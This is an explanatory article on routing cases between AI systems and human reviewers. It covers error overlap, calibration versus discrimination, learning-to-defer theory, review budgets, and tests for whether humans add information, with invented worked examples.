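# Directing Human Attention to AI Blind Spots

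## Why a second check often repeats the first

Organisations that use AI systems for consequential work usually have people check the output. Radiologists read scans that software has already scored, programmers review code that a model wrote, and paid raters judge whether a chatbot's answer is true. A check can correct an error only when the person would get right a case that the system got wrong. Research on directing human attention to AI blind spots is about how to bring people to those cases. A blind spot is a kind of case that an AI system often gets wrong, whether or not it reports any uncertainty.

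The time available for checking is limited. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had set a goal of doubling output with AI. The number of code changes per reviewer about doubled, demand for review exceeded capacity, and the remaining human reviews were increasingly approvals without comment. The study is evidence that careful reading had become scarce, but not that lighter review let more faults through, since developers did not reverse a larger share of changes afterwards. When reviewers are this overloaded, a reviewer who makes the same mistakes as the AI takes up review time without adding protection, and one who overrules correct answers does harm.

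### Four joint outcomes

When an AI system and a person answer the same question separately, both may be right, both may be wrong, only the human may be right, or only the AI may be right. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) base their analysis in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* on these four outcomes. They call the share of cases in which only the human is right the *opportunity*, and the share in which only the AI is right the *risk*.

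In an invented example, an AI gets 870 of 1,000 items right. A human reviewer would correct 70 of its 130 errors but spoil 150 of its right answers.

| | Human right | Human wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right | 720 | 150 (risk, 15%) | 870 |
| AI wrong | 70 (opportunity, 7%) | 60 | 130 |
| Total | 790 | 210 | 1,000 |

The opportunity is of a plausible size. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) measured it at 8.9% in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, and Shi and colleagues measured it at 12.7% with one of their models.

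A *router* is the rule or model used to choose, case by case, between the AI's answer and the human's. An *oracle router* is hypothetical and picks a correct answer whenever the AI or the human has one. Here it would score 720 + 150 + 70 = 940. Nobody can build one, because it would need the correct answers in advance, but no real router can score higher.

The table shows how far that ceiling lies above the better party's score. Each party's score counts the cases both get right plus the cases it alone gets right. The oracle gets all of these cases right, so it beats the AI by the cases only the human gets right (the opportunity) and beats the human by the cases only the AI gets right (the risk). The better party already has the larger of these two groups, so the oracle adds only the smaller one. Shi and colleagues write this gain as min{Ω, R}, where Ω is the opportunity and R is the risk.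 In the example, the gain is 70 items, although the two parties differ on 220. The formula also shows why routing gets harder as systems improve, since the opportunity can never exceed the AI's error rate.

A real router can score below the AI alone as well as above it. Suppose human answers replace the AI's on 200 items drawn at random. On average, the human corrects 14 errors and spoils 30 right answers, so the expected total falls from 870 to 854. Now suppose a warning signal picks the 200 items, and they contain 80 of the AI's errors instead of the 26 expected by chance. If the human succeeds at the same rates as before, about 43 errors are corrected and about 21 right answers are spoiled. The expected total rises to about 892, with the same reviewer and the same number of reviews. At these rates, the 200 items must contain about 49 AI errors, nearly twice the number expected by chance,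 for review to raise the expected total.

The assumption that the rates stay the same is optimistic, because a signal that flags the AI's errors may do so by flagging hard questions, which people may also find hard.

### How much errors overlap

The number of AI errors a human can catch depends on both their accuracy and how much their errors overlap. If the AI were still right on 870 items and the human on 790, and their errors were statistically independent, the human would be right on about 103 of the items the AI got wrong. If the human also got all of those items wrong, a reviewer who is right 79% of the time would catch none of the AI's errors. The 70 in the table reflects a moderate overlap.

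*Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) makes the same point about one language model checking another. If one checker wrongly accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%, and their errors are independent, both accept the same false claim 0.5% of the time. The weaker checker then exposes nine tenths of the stronger one's mistakes by disagreeing. If their errors overlap completely, the shared errors rise to 5% and the weaker checker exposes none, even though each checker is as accurate as before. An observer who sees only that the two agree cannot tell whether their errors are independent or overlapping, because agreement looks the same when both are right and when both have made the same mistake.

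Language models sit well towards the bad end of that range. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60% of the time, compared with a third if they had chosen at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even across different companies and designs, so replacing the checker with a better model may add less independence than it seems to. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors weaken voting. In its benchmark, the models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, although at least one of the 15 was right on 98.4% of the questions.

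People share errors with machines too, even when they have never seen the machine's answer. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, reanalysed ten datasets, including skin-cancer diagnosis, deepfake detection and predictions of rearrest. They simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge a case separately and a second person breaks the tie if they disagree. When the AI was wrong and the first person had disagreed with it, the second person also disagreed with the AI in only 47% of cases. Since no advice had swayed the second person, the cases that mislead the AI probably tend to mislead people as well.

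Even so, a human checker is usually less redundant than another model. Shi and colleagues found an error correlation of 0.41 between people and models, compared with 0.60 between the two commercial models they tested, Sonnet and Gemini. In *Complementarity in human-AI collaboration*, Hemmer, Schemmer and colleagues (2025) trace the difference to two sources. One is information. A radiologist can talk to the patient, for example, while the software has only the scan. The other is capability, because people and models process the same information differently. In one of their experiments, people who estimated house prices saw a photograph that the pricing model lacked, and the teams outperformed both the people and the model working alone. Even a diligent reviewer has little to add without extra information or a different skill.

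### Advice, combination and routing

People and AI systems can share a decision in three ways. In the *advice* arrangement, the AI makes a recommendation and a person decides. This is by far the most studied arrangement. In more than 95% of the systems reviewed in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a human made the final decision after input from the AI. The quality of the decision then depends on whether the person can tell good advice from bad.

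In *combination*, the human and the AI answer separately and a fixed rule merges the answers, by averaging, voting or a tiebreak. The appeal is that neither answer influences the other. Berger and colleagues found that their tiebreak procedure beat advice in all ten datasets, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, even though the tiebreakers did poorly when the AI was wrong. The AI was right in 77% of cases, and tiebreakers backed it often enough in those cases to outweigh the errors they let through. The procedure doesn't save human attention, because a person must still judge every case, and 22% to 49% of cases needed a second person. *The hybrid confirmation tree* (2026), a companion work on the procedure, found that it also depends on the human and the AI making different errors.

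*Routing* sends each case to one party and uses that party's answer. *Deferral* means handing a case to a person instead of accepting the AI's answer. Of the three arrangements, only routing lets people skip most of the cases, so it is the natural choice when review time is short. According to *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), routing helps only when humans are more accurate than the AI on the cases they receive, even if they are less accurate overall. In the worked example, the human is less accurate than the AI across all 1,000 items but gets about 142 of the 200 well-chosen items right, compared with the AI's 120. The arrangements can be combined, for instance by routing doubtful cases to a person and then showing that person evidence the AI has gathered.

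### What a team has to beat

Whether a human-AI team has succeeded depends on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone use *human augmentation* for a team that does better than the human alone, and *human-AI synergy* for one that does better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Most other researchers call the stricter result *complementarity*. The random routing above meets only the first standard. Its score of 854 is much higher than the human's 790 but lower than the 870 the AI would have scored alone. A study that compared the team only with the human would report a success.

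Hemmer and colleagues note that many studies that found teams outperforming individuals did not compare the teams with the AI alone. Studies still often omit this comparison. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) collected 1,955 measured effects of working with generative AI, of which only 171 came with a result for the AI alone. On average, teams did better than the human but worse than whichever of the human and the AI did better alone. Comparing teams only with humans is still appropriate where law or ethics requires a human decision, because the AI cannot be used alone and the useful question is whether it improves the human's work.

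### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

A router usually relies on the AI's *confidence*, its estimate of the probability that its answer is right. Developers can read confidence from the probabilities a language model assigns to its possible answers, ask the model for a number, or sample several answers and count how many agree.

*Calibration* is how closely a system's stated confidence matches its accuracy, on average. When a well-calibrated system gives answers at 80% confidence, about 80% of them are right. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups answers by confidence, finds the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers, and averages those gaps, weighted by group size.

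*Discrimination* is how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. Researchers often measure it by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. AUROC is 0.5 for chance and 1 for perfect separation.

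A score can have either property without the other. The AI in the worked example is right 87% of the time. If it attached a confidence of 87% to every item, it would be perfectly calibrated but useless for routing. Any cut-off would send the reviewer all 1,000 items or none, and a reviewer with time for 200 would have to pick them at random, with the loss already described. Grimbly (2026), in *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence*, gives the example of a model that is right 30% of the time and always reports 30%. If the system instead reported 99% on every right answer and 97% on every wrong one, it would be badly overconfident about its errors, but a cut-off at 98% would send the reviewer exactly the 130 wrong answers.

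*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) defends calibration, arguing that AUROC is harder to interpret and less useful in deployment because it ignores whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. This is a good objection when someone must set a cut-off in advance, or when a router compares the AI's confidence with a person's, which requires both to be on the same scale. But if a team can review 200 items and wants the 200 most likely to be wrong, only the order of the scores matters. Correcting the scores with a formula that preserves their order cannot change which items the team reviews.

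Grimbly found that models' confidence was least reliable for ordering answers on the material where they made most of their mistakes. Seven open models answered school and university questions in English and in 16 African languages. The AUROC of their confidence was 0.82 in English and 0.60 in the African languages. To keep its errors at the English rate, a model could answer only 7.6% of the African-language questions and would have to hand over the rest. Recalibration did not raise that share. When Grimbly restricted the English set to its hardest questions, so that accuracy matched, the gap nearly vanished, because confidence ordered those English answers poorly too.

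Even a high AUROC would solve only part of the problem, because it measures how well a signal separates the AI's right answers from its wrong ones, and routing also depends on whether the human would do better. In the example, a perfect detector of AI errors would send the reviewer 130 items, and the reviewer would also be wrong on 60 of them.

### Confident errors and overreliance

Routing by confidence can send errors to a reviewer only when the AI reports low confidence in its answers. In the more successful version of the example, the 200 items sent for review contained 80 of the AI's 130 errors. If those items were selected for low confidence, the other 50 errors are among the 800 answers that the AI gave with more confidence and nobody reads. The reviewer would have corrected about 27 of those 50. Shi and colleagues warn that confidence-based routing may keep such confidently wrong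 answers from human review.

Checking a model against itself has a similar limit. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, for example that sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two and that it is larger. If a model accepts both, software can detect the contradiction without doing any arithmetic. But if it accepts only the false claim, its answers are consistent, and the check can't distinguish them from correct ones. Finding such errors requires outside information, such as a record of the kinds of cases the system has failed on before. That record may still miss a *novel failure*, an error of a kind absent from the data used to build or test the warning signal.

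Errors that reach a person can still get through. *Overreliance* is accepting an AI's wrong answer when one would have got it right, or might have questioned it, alone. *Underreliance* is rejecting an AI's correct answer. Which one dominates depends on the setting. In the datasets of Berger and colleagues, underreliance hurt the teams more than overreliance did. People whose first judgement conflicted with correct advice took the advice only 34% of the time, while people whose correct judgement conflicted with wrong advice kept their own answer 80% of the time.

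Overreliance is especially harmful when a human checks an AI's answers, because it turns cases that only the human would have got right into cases that both get wrong. Suppose the reviewer in the worked example sees the AI's answer first and leans towards it. The reviewer now spoils 80 right answers instead of 150, but corrects only 40 errors instead of 70. The number of cases the reviewer gets right rises from 790 to 830, while the most that any router could get right falls from 940 to 910. Shi and colleagues observed the same pattern with one of their two forms of AI assistance. The raters' overall accuracy rose slightly, but they corrected fewer of the model's errors.

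## What theory says about when to hand a case to a person

### Abstaining when unsure

The earliest theory of routing does not model the person who receives the case. A *classifier* is a program that assigns each input to one of several categories, and with a *reject option* it may also decline to answer. Chow showed in 1970 that if a wrong answer carries a penalty of 1 and every abstention carries the same penalty c, the classifier should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident (summarised in Mozannar and Sontag, 2020, *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*). Answering with probability p of being right carries an average penalty of 1 − p, so abstaining is better when p is below 1 − c. If the penalty for abstaining is a fifth of the penalty for an error, the cut-off is 80%.

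*The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) proves the condition under which raising the confidence cut-off makes a system's remaining answers more accurate: the answers in any band of confidence must be no more accurate, on average, than the answers above that band. In Doku's tests, the condition nearly held when the system was unsure because it had little data on a user or item. It failed on film ratings that had drifted over time, where a confidence score based on the number of past ratings did no better than abstaining at random.

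A reject option also applies the same penalty to every abstention, whatever happens to the case next. In most organisations a person then has to decide the case, and that person handles some kinds of case better than others.

### The deferral rule

Let a(x) be the probability that the AI is right on case x, h(x) the probability that the human is right, and c the cost of asking the human, as a fraction of the cost of an error. Accepting the AI's answer costs 1 − a(x) on average, and asking the human costs 1 − h(x) + c. Asking is therefore cheaper when

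h(x) − a(x) > c.

Mozannar and Sontag prove that when there is no penalty for asking a person, a router that follows this rule makes the fewest errors possible with the information it has about each case. Their analysis also covers a penalty for asking, which may vary from case to case.

The rule can pick very different cases from a confidence cut-off. Suppose there are two groups of 100 cases each:

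| | AI right | Human right | Change from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60% | 55% | −5 points |
| Group B | 80% | 92% | +12 points |

The AI alone gets 140 of the 200 cases right, and the human alone gets 147. A confidence cut-off of 70% hands over group A, the 100 cases where the AI is less sure, and the total falls to 135. Handing over 100 cases at random would do better, with an expected total of 143.5. The deferral rule hands over group B instead, and the total rises to 152, more than either the AI or the human gets alone. The rule hands over group B as long as the burden of asking the human is counted as no more than 0.12 of an error per case.

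A confidence cut-off works if the human is equally accurate on every case, because h(x) is then a constant and the deferral rule becomes a cut-off on a(x). *Predict Responsibly* (Madras, Pitassi and Zemel, 2017) proves this equivalence in general, showing that the reject option is the special case of deferral in which the human's expected loss is the same on every case. Low confidence also puts cases in the right order when human accuracy varies, provided that human accuracy falls more slowly than the AI's as cases get harder. The example breaks that condition, because the AI's accuracy drops by 20 points from group B to group A and the human's drops by 37.

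Madras and colleagues illustrate the problem with skin cancer. A model may be poor at detecting melanomas that lack pigment, and its low confidence may reflect this accurately. If the doctor is even worse at detecting them, the model should still answer. Likewise, if a doctor's decisions are biased against a group of patients, a less biased model should hand over fewer of that group's cases.

### Learning the rule from past cases

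Nobody knows a(x) and h(x) for an individual case, so a developer has to estimate them from records that contain the input, the right answer and the human's answer. Madras and colleagues introduced the name "learning to defer" for training a system to do this. Their loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, is a sum over past cases:

L = Σ [(1 − s) · ℓ(y, AI's answer) + s · ℓ(y, human's answer)].

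Here y is the right answer, ℓ is the penalty for a poor answer, and s is 1 if the system hands the case over and 0 if not. Each case adds only the penalty of whichever party answered it. Training adjusts the AI's answers and the choice of s, but not the human's answers. Madras and colleagues tested the method with simulated decision-makers who were accurate, biased or inconsistent, and found that deferral could make the whole system more accurate and fairer. Those results show that the method can adapt to a known pattern of human error, but not that real people's errors are regular enough to learn.

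Training works by small adjustments, and a plain count of errors changes in jumps, so developers minimise a smooth substitute called a *surrogate loss*. Mozannar and Sontag's substitute treats "defer" as one more possible answer. A classifier for K categories gets K + 1 scores, and the usual softmax formula turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. The share of answer k is p(k) = exp(g_k) / Σ exp(g_j), where g_k is its score and the sum runs over all K + 1 options. The loss on one case is

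L = −log p(y) − [m = y] · log p(defer),

where m is the human's answer and [m = y] is 1 if the human was right and 0 otherwise.

The term −log p(y) is the ordinary loss for training a classifier, and it is large when the right answer has a small share. The term with p(defer) is large when "defer" has a small share, but it counts only on cases that the human got right. On those cases the two terms compete, because the shares must add up to 1. On all other cases, training pushes only towards the right answer.

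Mozannar and Sontag show that, with enough data and a flexible enough model, the AI's best answer gets a share of a(x) / (1 + h(x)) in this competition, and "defer" gets h(x) / (1 + h(x)). The larger share therefore belongs to whichever party is more likely to be right. In group B of the example, the shares are 0.42 for the best answer and 0.48 for "defer", so the case goes to the human. In group A they are 0.39 and 0.35, so the AI answers. An extra setting can lower the weight of the first term on cases the human got right, so that the model uses less of its capacity on them and more on the human's mistakes.

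A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it leads to the best possible rule. Mozannar and Sontag's proof of consistency assumes a model that can represent any function, which real models cannot do. In *Who Should Predict?*, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) showed that Mozannar and Sontag's loss and a later alternative lack a more practical guarantee, that minimising the loss will find a classifier and router that together make no errors whenever such a pair exists among those permitted. They proposed a loss with that guarantee but could not establish whether it was also consistent in the original sense. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2024) sought losses with both properties in *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer*, and *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) extended this work to routers that choose among several experts.

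All these methods assume the people who review cases later will be right and wrong on the same kinds of case as the people in the records. Different reviewers, or the same reviewers under more time pressure, would change h(x) without changing anything the router can measure. The records also contain no novel failures, so the estimates may not hold for those failures.

### Training the router after the classifier

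An organisation that buys its model from another company usually cannot retrain it together with a router. It can leave the model as it is, estimate separately how likely the model and the human are to be right, and hand a case over when the human is more likely to be right. With unlimited data and flexible models, this also leads to the best rule.

Mozannar and Sontag show how training a classifier separately from the router, which decides which cases go to a human, can fail when the classifier is limited. In their example, the classifier must separate two categories with a straight line, and the data contain a large group and a small one. The human judges the large group perfectly, but no straight line can separate its categories. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and will probably separate neither. When the two train together, the classifier can fit only the small group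 while the router sends the large one to the human. The advantage of training them together comes from the classifier's limits, so it should shrink as models become more capable.

*Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (DeSalvo, Mohri and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual *two-stage* method. The trained model is fixed and becomes one of several experts. A router then learns to choose an expert for each input. Each choice carries a penalty if the expert is wrong, and can also carry a fee for using that expert. The surrogate loss used to train the router penalises it for giving a low score to any expert that would have been right.

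Two-stage training normally requires every expert's answer to every training example, which is expensive when the experts are people or large models. DeSalvo and colleagues ask at most one expert per example, and ask more often where the routers still under consideration disagree. In their experiments, this matched the accuracy of standard training with less than 40% of the queries. The method reduces the work of collecting training data, but not the reviewers' workload in daily use.

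The case against training in stages is stronger for goals other than accuracy. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, point out that a fair classifier and a fair human can form an unfair team, because the router decides which cases each of them answers. They also prove a limit on the common shortcut of labeling each past case "defer" or "keep" and training a router to predict the label. A single label merges some of the four joint outcomes a case can have, so for any fixed way of assigning the labels, two situations can produce the same labels but need different routers.

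### When reviewing time is limited

When reviewing time is fixed, deferral becomes a ranking problem. In *To Ask or Not to Ask*, Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025) prove which cases are best to select when the system may consult a human on at most a given share of them. Applied to deferral, their result means ranking cases by the expected gain, h(x) − a(x), and handing them over from the top until the time runs out or the gain reaches zero.

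In the two-group example, a reviewer with time for 50 cases should choose them all from group B, for an expected gain of six right answers. A reviewer with time for 150 should review only the 100 cases in group B, because reviewing another 50 from group A would lose 2.5 right answers on average.

The groups can make an exact budget hard to meet. If the router can tell only which group a case belongs to, a fixed rule must hand over all of group B or none of it, and neither choice uses exactly 50 reviews. With many groups of different sizes, finding the best set that fits the budget is a version of the knapsack problem, which is to pack the most valuable items into a limited space. Charusaie and Samadi prove that the deferral version is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large instance efficiently. The difficulty disappears if the router may choose some cases at random. The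 best rule is then to hand over every case where h(x) − a(x) is above some number k, and a random share of the cases exactly at k. Like c in the original rule, k sets how large h(x) − a(x) must be to justify the reviewer's time.

Both results limit the average share of cases that go to people. They do not model a queue that builds up on a busy day, or a reviewer who becomes less accurate as the queue grows.

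### Why calibrated confidence is not enough

A team without records of how the human and the AI did on the same cases might try to rely on each party's stated confidence. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that this is never entirely safe. They consider a yes-or-no question on which two or more parties each give a calibrated probability of yes, and a fixed rule turns those probabilities into a final answer. They show that any rule at least as accurate as the *least* accurate party in every possible setting must always follow the same party, except possibly where another party is completely certain.

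An invented set of 100 cases shows how a sensible rule can do worse than everyone involved:

| Cases | Human's probability of yes | AI's probability of yes | Cases where yes is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80% | 80% | 40 |
| 10 | 80% | 40% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 80% | 0 |
| 40 | 40% | 40% | 20 |

A team that follows whichever party is more confident can do worse than either party alone, even when both are perfectly calibrated. In an example with 100 yes-or-no cases, the human gives 50 cases an 80% probability of yes, and the correct answer is yes in 40 of them. The human gives the other 50 a probability of 40%, and the correct answer is yes in 20. The AI's probabilities are split and calibrated in the same way, but the two disagree on 20 cases. Each party answers yes when its probability is above one half, and each is right on 70 cases. The team is right on only 60, because the more confident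 party is wrong in all 20 disagreements. Averaging the two probabilities also gets 60 cases right.

The rule fails because calibration describes the average over all cases given the same probability, not the smaller set where the other party disagreed. A team with records of both parties' answers would notice the pattern, answer no whenever the two disagreed, and get 80 cases right.

As Peng and colleagues explain, the theorem does not apply to a team in two cases. The first is when the person's and the model's errors are independent, as classic results on majority voting assume, though nobody can guarantee this. The second is when the team can learn from data on their joint behaviour, as in learning to defer. The exception for certainty also suggests a modest design in which one party decides every case and the other overrules only obvious mistakes.

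The theorem optimistically assumes that the person gives calibrated probabilities, but people often give poorly calibrated ones. This makes the negative result more widely relevant but weakens the exception, because a person who claims to be certain can still be wrong. The theorem is also a worst-case result, showing that each rule fails in some setting but not how common such settings are.

### How much the router must know

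In *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration*, Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues (2026) ask how detailed both parties' knowledge must be. They describe this detail by how finely each party divides cases into groups. An estimate is calibrated for a given division if it matches the true frequency within each group. The coarsest division puts all cases into one group, and the finest gives every distinct input its own group.

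A router whose estimates are calibrated for some division of cases into groups provably makes the fewest possible errors if and only if no group mixes cases that the human should take with cases that the AI should keep. In the two-group example, the human is right on 73.5% of cases overall. A router that uses this figure for every case is calibrated for the coarsest division, which puts all cases in one group. It hands group A to the human because the AI is right on only 60% of those cases, and it leaves group B with the AI, which is right on 80%. Both decisions are wrong, even though 73.5% is an accurate estimate of the human's overall performance.

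Giving the router the AI's confidence as an input fixes the problem in this example, because the router can then learn the human's accuracy separately for cases where the AI is 60% confident and cases where it is 80% confident. Nalisnick and colleagues recommend this for learning to defer in general. The system built by Madras and colleagues does this, but most later systems do not. The added input does not help when the AI is equally confident about two kinds of case and the human is good at only one of them.

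The requirement is also harder to meet when the human is more expert. A specialist may be reliable on some narrow kinds of case and unreliable on similar-looking ones, and the router has to learn to tell them apart. A router that could always do so might have learned enough of what the specialist knows to make the specialist unnecessary.

Information that only the human has creates an error that training cannot remove. Suppose the AI is right on 80% of a certain kind of scan. A doctor who also talks to the patient is right 95% of the time when the conversation is informative, which happens in half the cases, and 55% of the time otherwise. The router has only the scan, so it compares the AI's 80% with the doctor's average of 75% and gives every case to the AI. Someone who knew which conversations were informative would hand only those cases to the doctor and reach 87.5%. Nalisnick and colleagues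 prove that this loss disappears only if the hidden information never changes whether the AI or the human is better on a given input. More data or a larger router would not help, but asking the doctor a quick question before routing might.

In this framework, the human has internal probabilities that are calibrated for some division of cases, and answers by drawing at random from them. Nalisnick and colleagues argue that such favourable assumptions make their negative results more general. The routing theorem assumes only that the human has a stable probability of being right on each kind of case. That assumption can still fail, for instance if a reviewer examines a case more carefully because the system has flagged it.

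### Combining information instead of choosing a party

Assigning a case to either the AI or the human can waste information when each knows something the other doesn't. Pugnana and colleagues construct an example with four possible diagnoses and two binary facts. The AI has one fact, perhaps from vital signs, and the human has the other, perhaps from the patient's account. Each fact rules out two diagnoses, and together they always identify the right one. If each party guesses at random between the two diagnoses left, each is right half the time, and no router can do better than that. A model with both facts is always right.

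The limit of one half applies only if the human guesses at random. A human who always assumed the same value for the AI's fact would be right whenever that assumption was true. A router could learn to hand over those cases and reach 75% accuracy, but a system that used both facts would still do better.

Their alternative, *learning to ask*, requests information from the human and gives it to a second model, which makes the prediction. The information can be a diagnosis, a test result or a written note. Ordinary deferral is the special case in which the second model repeats the human's answer. In their experiments, the method did better than deferral when people supplied more than an answer. It assumes the person can pass on the useful information in a form a model can use, and it needs training data that include this information.

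Combining an AI's answer with a person's can count the same evidence twice. Suppose the AI gives yes a probability of 80%, and a human who is right 80% of the time also says yes. If their errors are independent, the combined probability is about 94%. If the human drew the same conclusion from the same evidence, it should stay at 80%. Nalisnick and colleagues found signs of this problem in 28,997 human judgements of images. When people and the classifier had the same image, the best-calibrated classifier never gave the best combined prediction. It did in a second test, on skin lesions, where the classifier had only the image and a simulated human had only the patient's details.

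The gain from combining human and machine judgments depends on how correlated their errors are. *Bayesian Modeling of Human–AI Complementarity* (Steyvers et al., 2022) studied this in theory and with an image-classification task. It showed that the combination can outperform both parties even when one is more accurate than the other, as long as the accuracy gap stays within a limit. That limit shrinks as the correlation between the human's and the machine's confidence scores rises.

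The simpler problem of averaging two numerical estimates shows why. Suppose both estimates are right on average, the better one has a typical error of 1, the worse one has a typical error of k, and the correlation between their errors is ρ. The average beats the better estimate only if k² + 2ρk < 3. With independent errors, the worse estimate can have errors up to 1.73 times as large and still help. At a correlation of 0.5 the limit is 1.30, and at a correlation of 1 the worse estimate cannot help at all. Giving more weight to the better estimate widens the range of k for which combining helps, but choosing the weights well requires knowing the correlation. A single correlation for a whole task also describes only how much combining can help on average, and does not identify the cases that need a person.

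*A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) applies the same idea to choosing an AI. It measures the AI's *marginal value*, meaning how much the AI improves decisions beyond what the human's own information already allows. An AI that gets better at what an expert already knows will score higher when tested alone but add almost nothing to the expert's decisions. The measure assumes the human makes the best possible use of all the information, so real teams may gain less.

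### Testing whether the human knows anything more

Data can help show whether a person has information that the AI lacks. *Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) presents a test that works even when the person is no more accurate than the AI. The test pairs cases that look identical in the recorded data, then randomly chooses whether to swap the expert's two decisions within each pair. Repeating this creates many artificial versions of the record. If the expert used only the recorded data, the swapped decisions should match the outcomes about as well as the real ones. If the real decisions match better than almost all the swapped versions, the expert was probably using something that the data leave out.

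Alur and colleagues applied the test to 3,617 emergency patients with bleeding in the digestive tract. Physicians often assess such patients with the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which uses nine recorded characteristics. About 42% of the patients turned out to need admission, but the physicians admitted 86%, and their decisions were right 55% of the time. Admitting every patient with a score above 1 would have been right 60% of the time and caught 98% of the patients who needed admission, compared with the physicians' 99%. On accuracy alone, the score seems like a reasonable replacement for the physicians.

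The test suggested that the physicians did have information beyond the score. Among 1,000 pairs of patients with identical characteristics, swapping the physicians' decisions would have made the record worse in 42 pairs and better in only two, which is very unlikely if the physicians had no extra information. They may have considered whether a patient takes blood thinners, for example, which the score does not include. The other 956 pairs did not affect the result because the two patients had received the same decision or had the same outcome. The test is therefore much better at detecting extra information than at measuring how much there is.

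It also assumes that the expert's decision does not change the outcome. This is less likely to hold in emergency medicine, although at these hospitals separate specialists usually decided on urgent treatment. Matching is difficult with images or long texts because hardly any two cases are alike. A user can instead match cases that received the same prediction from a particular AI, which tests whether the expert adds anything to that prediction.

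*Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, treats a positive result as a necessary condition for useful expertise but not as proof of it. Some unrecorded factor may influence both the decision and the outcome without the adviser using it as information. The study recommends looking for other evidence, such as accounts of how advisers decide.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, estimate an upper limit on how much unused information could improve decisions. This limit holds however the human makes decisions. They also found that AI models with more information that people lacked produced larger improvements over people working alone, though improving on people alone is a weaker standard than complementarity.

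Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value* that the value of consulting the human equals the average loss from keeping the AI's decision after learning the human's view. That value is zero if no view the human might give would change the decision, even if the human knows something the AI doesn't.

Suppose an AI puts the chance of disease at 60%, and a radiologist's reading would either lower it to 30% or raise it to 80%. If a missed disease and a false alarm are equally bad, treatment makes sense above 50%, so the lower reading would reverse the decision. If a missed disease is five times as bad, treatment makes sense above about 17%, and the patient gets treated whatever the radiologist finds. The simple deferral rule counts all errors equally, so it gives the same answer in both cases.

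Shah and colleagues tested the idea on 500 chest X-rays, looking separately at each pairing of five radiologists with five conditions. When false alarms and misses were equally bad, the more a radiologist's reading improved the model's prediction on an X-ray, the more estimated value it tended to have for the decision. The correlation was positive in all 25 pairings and averaged 0.48. It disappeared when false alarms were five times as bad as misses. The reading then had no estimated value for the decision in 97.4% of the cases where the radiologist and the model disagreed most.

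They also compared ways of choosing 10% of the X-rays for review, treating both kinds of error as equally bad. Choosing by the expected effect on the decision added 8.8 correct decisions per 100 X-rays, and choosing the model's least confident cases added 7.4. Choosing by how much the radiologist's reading should improve the prediction added 4.6, and random choice added 3.9. A simple learned deferral classifier added only 2.9, though a more flexible version came closer to the best method. Each classifier had only a few hundred X-rays per radiologist and condition to learn from, so the theoretically better rule can do worse than choosing by the model's confidence when there is little data on the human.

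The setting favoured human review because the "right" answer was the majority view of the other four radiologists and the model made many mistakes. Even reviewing randomly chosen X-rays added about four correct decisions for every ten reviewed.

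## Tests on inputs and failures the system has not met before

Developers fit deferral rules to past cases, so a router can do well on every test its developer ran and still miss a new kind of failure. Whether a warning signal detects such a failure depends on what caused it.

Sometimes the input looks unusual, as when a clinic's new camera takes pictures that differ in colour and sharpness from those in the training data.

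Sometimes the input looks ordinary but the right answer has changed. Suppose a program uses weather and river-flow readings to predict whether the water will be too warm for salmon, and biologists lower the safe limit from 18°C to 17°C. The readings look the same as before, but the program is now wrong on days when the water is between 17°C and 18°C.

Sometimes a system is confidently wrong about input that looks familiar, even though nothing has changed. For example, a language model may learn a popular misconception from its training text and give it as the answer every time.

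### What each signal can detect

Confidence reveals an unusual input only if the system becomes less sure when the input is strange, and ordinary training does not guarantee this. Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) note in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* that simple confidence rules can fail when the data change or when the human expert is a specialist. Disagreement among models can help because models that agree on familiar inputs may give different answers on strange ones. A distance check directly measures how far an input lies from the training data, but only in the features it uses. A learned router applies a rule fitted to past cases, which may not hold for unfamiliar inputs.

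None of these signals can detect by itself that the correct answer has changed. Each is a fixed calculation on the input, so an input that looks the same as before gets the same value. A second model would help only if it had newer information.

When a model is confidently wrong on familiar input, neither its confidence score nor the input's distance from the training data will flag the error. A second model can expose the error if it does not make the same mistake. A learned router or a written description of past failure patterns can catch it if similar errors are already on record, but then the failure is not novel.

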